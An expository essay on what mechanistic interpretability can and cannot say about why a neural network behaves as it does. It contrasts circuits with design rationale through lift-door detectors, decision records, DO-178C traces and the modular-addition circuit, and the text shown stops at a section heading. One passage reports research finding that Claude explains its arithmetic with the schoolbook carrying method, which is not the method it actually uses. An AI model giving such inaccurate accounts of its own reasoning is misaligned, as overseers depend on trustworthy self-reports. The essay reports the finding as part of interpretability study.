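# Mechanism and design rationale: what reverse-engineered circuits can say about why a neural network behaves as it does

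## Four questions hidden in "why does it do that?"

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by identifying its internal parts and tracing how they affect one another. Design rationale, an older idea from engineering, covers the reasons for a design decision: what the designers intended, which alternatives they rejected, what they assumed and what they traded away. Either can answer "why does it do that?", and for most machines treating them as the same does little harm, since somebody can usually supply both. Neural networks are an exception because researchers can now describe how some of their internal parts compute, but no engineer decided that those parts should exist.

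### A lift door

A lift shows the difference. A passenger steps into the doorway while the door is closing, and the door stops and reopens. Why did it do that?

A repairer would answer by describing the door's parts. *Door Reversal Devices*, by the historian Lee Gray in Elevator World, describes an early version in which a lamp on one side of the doorway shines a beam onto a photoelectric cell on the other. When a passenger blocks the beam, the cell trips a relay in the circuit that drives the door, and the door reverses. The mechanism is these parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the behaviour. Someone could work it out by taking the door apart, without knowing who built it.

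The designers would answer by saying what they intended. Luther Kinnard and James Dunlop, two engineers at Westinghouse, applied for a patent on the device in January 1929, writing that they wanted to prevent passengers "from being injured by a premature closing of the gate". Later inventors also described what they thought was wrong with rival designs. Some doors had a flexible rubber edge with a switch inside, which reversed the door once it touched somebody. In a 1952 patent, two engineers at the lift maker Otis preferred to sense the passenger while the door was still some distance away, so that it need not hit anyone. Four years later, a lift installer complained that even a door that never touches people can scare them when it starts to close, and recommended a pressure mat in the floor.

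Another answer is historical. According to Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935*, lifts acquired automatic sliding doors in the 1920s, and only then could a door close on someone by itself. For a while many lifts still had an attendant who watched the doorway, but by the 1950s lifts that passengers operated themselves were spreading, and these had nobody to watch it. LEIA's *Lift door passenger protection devices* (2018), a notice from the British lift industry's trade association, says the standards for new lifts long required only a simple device such as a single beam, but that since 2003 the accessibility standard has called for a detector covering the full height of the door. The European standard of 2014, quoted in Elevator World's *EN 81-20's Impact on Elevator Door Detectors*, requires the device to detect an object 50 mm across anywhere from 25 to 1,600 mm above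 the sill. Kinnard and Dunlop did not have this figure in mind, but because of it manufacturers now place light-emitting diodes less than 50 mm apart along the door edge, which gives a recent door a whole curtain of beams.

Passengers, meanwhile, have found their own use for the thing. They stick out an arm to hold the lift for a colleague who is late, a habit that Elevator World's *Let There Be Light* mentions with some irritation on behalf of everyone waiting on other floors. Elevator World's *Elevator Door Detector Light Curtains and Related Door-Closing Injuries* dates the practice of making the doors reopen to the arrival of automatic lifts in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. The door edge is good for holding the lift, and nobody built it for that. (Philosophers disagree about which of a part's effects deserve the name of function.)

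So someone who asks "why" can be asking for a mechanism, an intent, a history or a use. Intent and history are easy to confuse in an engineered product because its history consists largely of people making decisions. The difference is clear in a kidney, which has a history but no designer. The inside of a neural network is a stranger case, because people did design the process that produced it.

### Weights, data, objective, gradient descent

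A neural network is a long formula that turns numbers into other numbers. It consists of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from another unit by the weight, or strength, of their connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, takes in text converted to numbers and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text.

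A small but complete example is *microgpt*, in which the programmer Andrej Karpathy fits a working language model and everything needed to train it into 200 lines of code. The model trains on a list of 32,000 names and learns to predict the next letter of a name from the letters before it. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's post, the network has 4,192 weights and uses 27 symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for where a name begins or ends).

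The weights start out random, so at first the predictions are worthless. Training improves them by means of a training objective, a quantity that the procedure pushes up or down. For a language model it is normally prediction error. If *p* is the probability that the network gave to the letter that really came next, the error on that letter is

L = −ln *p*

which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. A network that spreads its bets evenly over 27 symbols gives each a probability of 1/27, and −ln(1/27) is about 3.3. That is where microgpt begins. After training, the error is about 2.37, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 11 for the correct letter. This is a modest improvement, but a good deal about names is unpredictable.

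Gradient descent is the method that brings the error down. Suppose the name is Anna, and the network has received "ann" and given a low probability to "a". For every weight *w*, the program calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error would rise if that one weight went up a little. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂L/∂w

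where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it takes another name and does the same again. Microgpt runs through 1,000 such steps, one name at a time, with a refinement called Adam that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Commercial language models have billions of weights or more and train on a vast body of text, but the loop is recognisably the same.

Nothing in this loop refers to vowels, or to how English names tend to end. If the finished network has a part that tracks vowels, it is there because thousands of small adjustments, each of which slightly lowered the error, happened to produce it. This is what people mean when they call networks "grown". Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, attributes the phrase to Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, and compares the developer to a gardener who chooses the species and puts up the trellis but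 doesn't decide where each leaf will go. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly point out that no human wrote a blueprint for the network.

The slogan is right about the inside of the network but misleading about everything around it, where people decide a great deal. They choose the architecture, which is the layout of units and connections before training. For microgpt, they chose a single layer and 16 numbers to represent each letter. They also choose the data, the objective and when to stop training. They stopped training microgpt after 1,000 steps, and for a large model the decision depends partly on money. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a language model's final prediction error is fairly predictable from its size and computing budget, and that laboratories plan their training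 runs accordingly.

These are all ordinary engineering decisions, and whoever makes them can write down their reasons and the options they rejected. But the reason for using 16 numbers per letter doesn't explain why any particular one of the 4,192 weights has the value it does. Karpathy could presumably defend each of the 200 lines of code he wrote, but he didn't choose any of the weights, which came from running that code.

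### Features and circuits

Nobody labelled the parts of a network, so researchers have to find out what they are. Some individual neurons respond to one recognizable thing. Amodei recalls early work on image networks in which one neuron responded to cars by combining signals from other neurons, including some that responded to wheels in the area underneath. But most neurons in language models each respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers now look for features, which are patterns of activity, often spread over many neurons, that represent some property of the input or of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. Using a technique that separates the neurons' mixed responses into features, Anthropic found more than 30 million in one mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects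 that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude, the company's language model. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude answers "Austin". The researchers found that Claude reached this answer in steps rather than by recalling a single memorised association. Features for Dallas being in Texas became active first and then connected with a separate representation of Austin as the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones mid-computation, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step helps produce the answer, because swapping a pattern that merely accompanied the computation would have made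 no difference.

The arithmetic case is odder, because Claude adds in a way few programmers would think to write. When it adds 36 and 59, one path through the network computes roughly how big the answer is while another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. If a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its own account doesn't explain the method it used.

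These findings are partial. Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the researchers see may come from the tools rather than the model. A full account of any large network is not in prospect soon, either. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand network mechanisms completely but has turned to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

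Even a complete account of the Dallas circuit would not answer all the questions we could answer about the lift door. It would give us the mechanism and a use, since the circuit helps the model answer questions about state capitals. As for intent, Anthropic's engineers surely wanted a model that gets geography right, but none of them decided that it should identify Texas before answering Austin. The circuit's history lies in the training run, which the experiment did not examine. Swapping features in a finished model can show that a part matters now, but not when it formed or what in the data or the objective caused it to form.

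Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, centres her research on this gap. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (September 2025), she said that most work in the field is "really trying to figure out how a model works", whereas she wants to know "why it works that way". One of her examples is the neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers intervened during training to stop these neurons from developing, performance improved, which suggests that the network doesn't need them. Saphra suggests they may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training, and possibly even a hindrance.

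Her "why" is a question about history. Someone who watched the training run closely enough could answer it, at least in principle, even if nobody intended anything. It is therefore a different question from an engineer's "why is this part here?", although the two sound identical.

### Why an assessor asks for reasons

The difference matters most when someone has to vouch for a system, as in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer typically writes it, and an assessor checks it for gaps.

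Test results are part of the evidence, but the lift door example suggests that they can't settle the matter alone, however many there are. A technician can pass a 50 mm rod up and down the doorway and show that the detector catches it every time. Whether 50 mm is small enough depends on what the figure is meant to protect. A detector adequate for an adult's leg may miss a toddler's wrist or a dog's lead. An assessor needs to know the reason for the figure, as well as the test result, to judge whether 50 mm is still small enough when the lift goes into a nursery school.

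Knowing why a part is there also helps people decide what to do when it fails. Under the European standard, a closing lift door may normally have up to 10 joules of kinetic energy. If the detector fails and the lift stays in service, the limit drops to 4 joules, and a warning must sound whenever the door closes. The people who wrote that rule could choose these safeguards because they knew what the detector was for.

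The assessor is worse off on both counts with a neural network. Tests cover a tiny share of the inputs the system may meet, and Amodei says companies keep AI out of many safety-critical uses partly because nobody can set firm limits on a model's behaviour. A good circuit analysis would help by showing how the model arrives at some of its outputs. But the network's documents still couldn't give a reason for any of its parts, whereas the lift's documents give one for each part.

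A training explanation might fill the gap: a circuit exists because, on the data the developers chose, it lowered the error they told the training procedure to lower. This explanation is attractive because it cites decisions that people actually made. It is much less clear that it can do for a circuit, in a safety argument, what Kinnard and Dunlop's stated purpose does for a lift door.

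## Design rationale: the reasons engineers record, and how safety assessors use them

Kinnard and Dunlop stated the purpose of a whole device. Most engineering decisions are much smaller and never appear in a patent. In an invented example, a modern lift of the same kind has a light curtain in the doorway that sends the door controller a message every 50 milliseconds, indicating whether the doorway is clear. If the light curtain's cable works loose, the messages stop and the door might close on somebody. The engineers therefore add a timeout that reopens the door after 200 milliseconds without a message. Why did they choose 200?

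Suppose the team has decided that the door may move at most 100 mm without fresh information from the detector. The door closes at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so in 200 ms it moves at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 m, or 60 mm. The team considered a 500 ms timeout, but the door could move 150 mm in that time. They also considered 100 ms, which would cut the distance to 30 mm, but in tests, electrical noise from the motor sometimes wiped out two messages in a row. That left 150 ms between good messages, so a 100 ms timeout would keep reopening the door when nobody was in the way.

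A decision's design rationale is the set of reasons its makers chose as they did. Here, the team wanted to keep the door from closing blind on a passenger. They rejected 100 ms and 500 ms, assumed a top speed of 0.3 m/s, and accepted 30 mm of extra blind travel to get fewer false alarms.

The requirement, "reopen the door after 200 ms without a message", specifies what the part must do but includes none of this. A requirement can be exact and complete without giving a reason. A description of behaviour contains even less, because it doesn't show what was intended. A technician who unplugs the cable will find that the door reopens after 200 ms, and would find the same if the programmer had meant to type 2,000 and typed 200 by mistake.

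A justification made up afterwards is harder to tell apart from a rationale because it looks like one. Suppose a new engineer, asked about the number years later, replies that 200 ms is too short for passengers to notice. This may be true, and it may even be a decent reason to leave the number alone, but it isn't why the team chose 200, because none of them thought of it. A genuine rationale can also be a poor one. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, list some ordinary reasons why software turns out as it does, such as a designer wanting to try a favourite idea or a company reusing old code to save money. If the team had copied 200 from their previous lift, "we copied it" would be the rationale.

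### Writing the timeout down

In 1970 the design theorist Horst Rittel and Werner Kunz devised the issue-based information system, or IBIS, a notation for arguments about planning problems, in which the parties often disagree about what the problem is. Its users write down an issue, the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. In the door example, the issue is how long the controller should wait. There are three positions, and "the door would move 150 mm" is an argument against one of them. Users can also link an issue to a more general one, such as how far a door may move blind.

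In the questions-options-criteria scheme, which dates from the late 1980s, designers state the tests they will apply to every option. The question is the same as before, and the options and criteria fit in a table.

| Option | Moves at most 100 mm without information | Tolerates two lost messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Yes (30 mm) | No |
| 200 ms | Yes (60 mm) | Yes |
| 500 ms | No (150 mm) | Yes |

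This makes the choice look almost inevitable, which is both the scheme's appeal and its danger. The figures in the middle column depend on the assumption about door speed but don't show it, so a reader who doesn't repeat the arithmetic won't notice it.

Many software teams now keep architectural decision records, short text files stored close to the code. One popular template states the whole decision in one sentence. For the timeout, it might read: "In the context of a closing door, facing the possible loss of the detector's signal, we decided for 200 ms and against 100 ms and 500 ms, to keep blind travel under 100 mm, accepting that long bursts of noise will sometimes reopen the door needlessly." The template has no slot for assumptions, so a careful author would add that the door must never close faster than 0.3 m/s. If the team later changes the decision, it leaves the old record unchanged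 and writes a new one.

### Identical code, different reasons

An engineer at a rival lift company could write the same timeout for a different reason, in a file identical to the first team's. His detector sends a message only every 100 ms, and his company has a rule that a controller should wait for two message intervals before treating a sensor as failed, so he sets the timeout to 200 ms. He never thinks about how far the door moves.

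These two artefacts are identical but have different rationales, so an artefact does not determine its rationale. No analysis of the code alone could therefore recover the reasons in both cases.

The two reasons lead to different decisions when the hardware changes. Suppose both buildings get a faster motor that closes the door at 0.6 m/s. The door then moves 120 mm in 200 ms, so the first team would have to shorten the timeout to between 150 ms, where noise starts to cause trouble, and about 167 ms, where the door reaches the 100 mm limit. The rival engineer would see no need to change it. If both buildings instead get a detector that sends a message every 20 ms, he would cut the timeout to 40 ms, and the first team could leave it alone.

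Code can still be evidence of reasons. If the first team had written the timeout as a distance divided by a speed, their reasoning would have been easy to see. The rest of a program often helps too. *Recognition and Representation of Design Decisions* (Ornburn and Rugaber) describes a loop that reads records from a file and counts them. A maintenance programmer who has to make the loop skip invalid records must decide whether the counter should now include them. Looking at how the program uses the counter later on can answer that. The programmer then knows what the counter does for the program today, but not whether the original programmer ever thought about invalid records.

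The example is small, and two teams with different reasons would probably write different programs if the programs ran to thousands of lines. Longer programs are also consistent with fewer rationales. But rejected alternatives are the part of a rationale that code is least likely to preserve, because the team left them out.

### Naur's case against documents

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that writing the reasons down could never be enough. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) held that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can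 relate each part to what it deals with in the world, explain why that part is as it is, and see how best to fit in a change.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of the second group's major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and relied on patches that would have ruined its structure. The first group spotted these cases at once and could suggest simple solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over the new compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still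 visible, but piecemeal additions had made that structure useless.

Naur also argued that better documents would not have saved it. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought people recognise such similarities much as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria they could write out as rules. He concluded that re-establishing a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". New programmers can build a theory of an old program with considerable effort, but it may differ from the original and may not even fit the code. He advised them to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh.

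The compiler story supports a weaker claim. The documents discussed the existing facilities at length, yet the second group, though well motivated, failed to use those facilities. People can evidently read an explanation of a design and miss its significance, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have written the explanation down. The claim that this is impossible has to rest on the argument about similarity, which concerns a skill. "We rejected 500 ms because the door would move 150 mm" is a fact about a past decision, and anyone can record it or learn it, including people who would redesign the door badly.

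Assessors seldom have to redesign anything, so a record of such facts should be more useful to them than it was to the second group. Naur's warning applies most strongly when the system changes and somebody has to judge whether the old reasons still hold. Even then, he was writing about programs whose theory somebody once had, and nobody can say that of a circuit in a neural network.

### Faking a rational process

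Parnas and Clements were just as sceptical that anyone designs software rationally. Customers can't say everything they want, facts that emerge halfway through overturn earlier choices, and people make mistakes. They advised teams to fake a rational process by writing the documents they would have produced if they had worked in the ideal order, beginning with the requirements and then dividing the program into modules before writing any code. Where information is missing, the team should mark the gap where the information belongs. If a later change makes a document wrong, the team should rewrite it "to look as if the change had been the original design".

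This seems likely to produce the made-up justification described above. Parnas and Clements defended it by comparing it to mathematics. Mathematicians rarely publish the first proof they find, which is often convoluted. They polish it because their readers want to know that the theorem is true and don't much care how anyone discovered it.

The comparison works for part of a rationale. A reader can check a polished proof line by line without trusting its author, and can check in the same way that 60 mm is less than 100 mm. But "We considered 100 ms and rejected it after the noise tests" is a claim about what happened, and polishing can't make it true. Parnas and Clements seem to have recognised this, since they depart from the ideal documents in one respect, by recording every alternative they considered and rejected, with their reasons for both. They also have the designers write the documents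 during the project and don't regard a decision as made until it is in the documents, so they fake mostly the order of events.

Their only evidence that the effort is worthwhile is a 1978 statement of software requirements for the A-7E aircraft, which Parnas helped write. Testers were still using it to choose their tests years after the software entered service. For people who maintain a system, a clean and current account is probably the most useful kind. An accident investigator might prefer the unrevised decision records, because what the team believed when it chose the number can matter a great deal.

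A newcomer who arrives after the designers have left can claim less than they could. Given the door speed and the 100 mm limit, she can show as well as they could that 200 ms is acceptable. She can also suggest why they chose it and support this with evidence, such as a noise test dated the week before 200 ms first appeared in the code. But she can't report that they rejected 500 ms unless a record or a witness confirms it.

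But she can also weigh the three values herself and decide to keep 200. That is a new decision with its own rationale, and she should sign and date it. Her rationale explains why the number is still there, but not how it got there.

### What design recovery adds to the code

Software engineers call this kind of reconstruction design recovery. In 1990 Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross tried to clarify the field's vocabulary, and the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reproduces their definitions. Reverse engineering identifies a system's components and the relations among them, and describes the system in another form or at a more abstract level. Design recovery is a branch of reverse engineering in which the analyst adds "domain knowledge, external information, and deduction or fuzzy reasoning" to observations of the system.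 For the timeout, the domain knowledge might be how fast lift doors usually close. The external information might include the detector's manual and old emails, and the deduction is the arithmetic that leads from 200 ms to 60 mm.

In a later survey of reverse engineering, Cross and colleagues describe four levels of understanding a program. The lowest concerns individual constructs in the code, the second how they fit together, and the third what a component does. The analyst asks why only at the top level, which includes the setting where the system operates. They say that reaching each of the upper two levels takes a conceptual leap. They also cite Rugaber's view that maintenance programmers need to know a decision, the alternatives to it, and the rationale for it. They add that the process that led to the decision is probably not in the code, so it has to be inferred, or "guessed", as they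 put it.

Ornburn and Rugaber give an example of how much a simple piece of code can leave unstated. A stack is a list in which the last item in is the first one out. In principle it can grow forever, but programmers often store it in an array of fixed length. Programmers who do this have decided that a stack of limited size is good enough for the program and that an array is a sensible way to store it. A reader can see the array in the code, but can't tell from the code whether anybody worked out how large the stack might get.

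A recovered design can be more accurate than an original document, which reflects what the designer had in mind and may no longer match the system, if it ever did. Cross and colleagues note that a description extracted from the code may lack some of the original design information, but that what it does contain should be accurate. If the design document gives a timeout of 250 ms and the code uses 200 ms, the recovered design will have 200 ms. However, recovered designs "may not be the original designs", according to a University of Washington lecture slide.

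### Traces in both directions

Safety assessors rarely demand the full rationale for every line of a program. In regulated industries they more often ask for traces, which are recorded links from a piece of the implementation to the requirement that justifies it. The best-known scheme is in DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software. It replaced a 1992 edition in December 2011, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). DO-178C doesn't cover lifts, but the timeout fits its scheme well enough.

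The top-level requirements apply to the whole system, such as that a closing door must not injure a passenger. The high-level requirements sit below them. George Romanski, a certification specialist, explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that these describe how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system, without necessarily reflecting its internal structure. For example, one might state that the door may not move more than 100 mm without fresh information from the detector.

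The engineers then design the software architecture, deciding, for example, which module monitors the detector and how data passes between modules. As they do so, they refine the high-level requirements into low-level ones that a programmer can code from directly, such as "Reopen the door if 200 ms pass without a message". According to Jama Software's *live traceability for airborne systems development*, developers must document links from the system requirements to the high-level requirements, from there to the architecture and the low-level requirements, and from these to the source code. They must also document links from both levels of software requirement to the test cases.

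The links have to work in both directions because each direction catches a different mistake. Someone working forwards starts from a requirement and looks for what implements it. If nothing implements the 100 mm requirement, somebody forgot it, and NASA's software handbook warns that a product with missing requirements may not meet its goals. Someone working backwards starts from the code and looks for the requirement that justifies it. Code with no such requirement may be left over from an earlier version, a sensible precaution that the programmer never told anyone about, or, as AFuzion's *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability* mentions, unused. The forward check alone would miss this code, because a program can meet every requirement and still contain plenty of it.

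Engineers sometimes need a requirement that doesn't follow from any higher one. For example, the team might decide that after a timeout the door should stay open for ten seconds to let the noise die down, even though no higher requirement mentions ten seconds. Aviation engineers call this a derived requirement, which is confusing because it comes from a development decision and not from refining a higher requirement. The 2011 edition tightened the rules for these requirements. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that developers must now give the "reason for their existence" and pass both the requirements and the reasons to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Those people might notice that the lift can't leave during the ten seconds its door is open, which could matter to firefighters.

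So DO-178C calls for an explicit reason where the upward link can't supply one. Its definition of a derived requirement also covers one that has an upward link but specifies behaviour beyond what the higher level requires. Under that definition the 200 ms figure might qualify too, because nothing above it mentions noise, and the team would then have to give the assessors a reason for it.

### Intent, correctness, innocuity

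DO-178C is long and tied to particular ways of working. In December 2015 the FAA held a workshop to see whether a few general properties could express the purpose of the existing rules for aircraft software and hardware. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA memorandum that isn't official guidance, explains the three properties that resulted.

The definitions of *Intent*, *Correctness* and *Innocuity* depend on a distinction between desired behaviour and defined intended behaviour. The desired behaviour is everything the stakeholders need from the product and every limit they place on it, including whatever the safety assessment and the regulations require. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of this, typically a set of requirements. A product has *Intent* if the record is a correct and complete account of the desired behaviour. It has *Correctness*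 if it does what the record specifies under all foreseeable operating conditions. It has *Innocuity* if the parts of it that the record doesn't require do nothing that would undermine the safety assessment.

A lift door could fail on any one of these while passing on the others. If 100 mm of blind travel is too much for a small child, the requirement is wrong, even if the code implements it perfectly. If the requirement is right but the programmer types 2,000 instead of 200, the product is incorrect. The controller might also contain a test routine from an older model that can hold the door shut. No requirement mentions the routine, so checking the product against its requirements might never reveal it. Holloway's two reasons for including Innocuity are derived requirements and this kind of reuse.

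Intent comes closest to design rationale, but it applies to the record as a whole and doesn't require a reason for each part. It also assumes that the stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and an applicant may state this assumption without justifying it. Parnas and Clements put stakeholders' lack of this knowledge first on their list of reasons why rational design never happens.

The working group that developed the properties first tried to write general criteria for judging whether a product has them. Case studies in 2018 revealed flaws in that approach, and the group turned to explicit arguments, much like safety cases, in which the applicant gives the reasons for believing that a particular product has each property.

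Engineers have since tried the method on neural networks. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes one that monitors the condition of a battery in an aircraft power supply. The engineers couldn't fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative, but they did establish Innocuity. Innocuity is the one property that doesn't depend on anyone having wanted the part, so an assessor can accept a part that nobody can give a reason for if someone can show that it does no harm.

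### What a trace leaves out

The upward links from the timeout lead to the 100 mm requirement and from there to the injured passenger, which fairly represents the team's intent. The links contain nothing about 100 ms or 500 ms, or about the trade-off between blind travel and false alarms. They also omit the door's top speed, unless somebody has made it a requirement or included it among the foreseeable operating conditions, which the Overarching Properties require applicants to record. If the team treats the 200 ms figure as derived, the reason recorded with it may include some of this information. Otherwise, the information is only in the design documents or in somebody's memory.

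The omission about speed could lead to someone being hurt. According to NASA's handbook, engineers can use traces to work out what else a change will affect. If the 100 mm limit drops to 80 mm, an engineer can follow the links to the timeout. But if the building's owner fits the faster motor, no requirement has changed, so there is no link to follow. The timeout stays at 200 ms and the door moves 120 mm blind, which exceeds the 100 mm limit.

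Unlike a rationale, a trace can also be correct when the requirement it cites played no part in the engineer's decision. Suppose the rival engineer is preparing his lift for an assessment. He finds the 100 mm requirement in the customer's specification, works out that at 0.3 m/s his door moves only 60 mm in 200 ms, and links his timeout to that requirement. An assessor can check the link. It is correct even though the engineer chose the timeout without considering the requirement, because a trace records only that a requirement justifies a piece of code.

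## Mechanism: what a circuit explanation establishes

A trace ends in a piece of code that an assessor can read. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is a circuit, which researchers have to reconstruct by experiment. Philosophers of science call this kind of result a mechanistic explanation.

### Explaining why by explaining how

A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts (which philosophers call entities), their activities and their organisation. A mechanistic explanation of circulation would describe heart chambers that contract, valves that let blood through in only one direction, and the order in which they work. The order matters because the heart would pump very little blood if the same valves opened at the wrong moments.

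Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe mechanistic explanation with a phrase from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, "explaining why by explaining how". The phrase fits one sense of "why". A description of the heart's chambers and valves explains why blood moves but not why animals have hearts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. Each explanation must be about the network itself, not the software around it, such as a chatbot's search tool. It must refer to things that really exist in the network. Evidence must be able to refute it. It must also be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process from cause to effect without gaps.

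This last condition excludes explanations that rest on a correlation or a general law. It also excludes telic explanations, which cite a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood."

The parts of a design rationale, such as intentions and rejected alternatives, are not steps between a network's input and its output. Even a complete circuit account that meets the definition therefore doesn't include a rationale. This point is only about definitions and leaves open whether circuits have purposes, but anyone who thinks they do needs evidence from outside the circuit account.

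Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at the upper two of three levels of analysis, which they borrow from the vision scientist David Marr. The lowest level concerns the physical machinery and the middle one the algorithm. At the highest, the analyst asks what the goal of the computation is and why the computation is appropriate to it. Even at the highest level, an analyst can show that a method suits a goal without knowing whether anybody chose it for that reason or it came about by accident, just as the newcomer at the lift company could show that 200 ms was acceptable.

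### Adding on a circle

The best-known complete example is a small network that does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models, to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Totals of 113 or more wrap around, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

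The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 comes between 49 and 51. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

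Nanda and his colleagues found that the network turns numbers into positions on a circle and adds the angles. It first converts each number *n* into two values, cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*), where

*w* = 2π*k*/113

These values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency *k* is the number of times the point goes round as *n* runs from 0 to 113. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

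At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves its point by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. The point for 100 lands at 140.2° after twelve full turns, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. The point for 50 lands at 70.1° after six full turns, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940.

The network next combines the two points using identities familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

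sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For 100 and 50 these come to −0.86 and −0.50, the coordinates of the point at 210.3°, which is the sum of the two angles. The network only approximates the multiplication. Nanda and his colleagues found that 433 of its 512 neurons closely follow a formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

To score a possible answer *c*, the network compares the angle of *c* with the angle of the sum:

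cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when the angles match. At frequency 14, the number 37 is also at 210.3°, after four full turns, so it scores 1. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number leaves its angle unchanged.

A single frequency is not enough in practice. At frequency 14, the number 45 is only 3.2° away from the right place and scores 0.998, which is very hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds the scores from all five frequencies, so each logit is roughly proportional to the sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five. The table shows the result for 100 + 50 with all five weighted equally, as they nearly are in the real network.

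| Frequency *k* | Score for 37 | Score for 45 | Score for 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The waves all peak at 37 and partly cancel everywhere else. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 53 and 21, tie at 2.59, well below the score for 37.

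### Breaking it to check

The rule "add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary" also predicts the network's answers and is much shorter, but it is a poor account of the mechanism because no part of the network carries out those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Evidence that the intermediate steps match has to come from inside the network.

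Much of that evidence came from ablation, which means removing something and seeing what happens. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the error rose considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

The circle account also implies that the neurons pass on everything important through ten channels, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only those ten channels halved the network's error, which was originally 0.00000024. Blocking them raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than the error of about 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

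They also replaced parts of the network with the formulas that were supposed to describe them. Replacing the 433 neurons with their product formulas raised the error by only 3% and changed none of the answers. This is a harder test than ablation because a wrong formula would have put wrong values into the rest of the computation.

Activation patching is a related test that researchers use widely on language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the network. The researcher records the network's activity on one input, runs it on an altered input, and then runs it again with one part's activity swapped from one run to the other. If the output changes, the part matters, as in the swap of Texas for California. For the adding network, a researcher could run 100 + 50 and 100 + 51, then run 100 + 50 again with the ten sine and cosine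 values copied from the second run. If the circle account is right, the answer should change from 37 to 38.

### Which "what if" questions it answers

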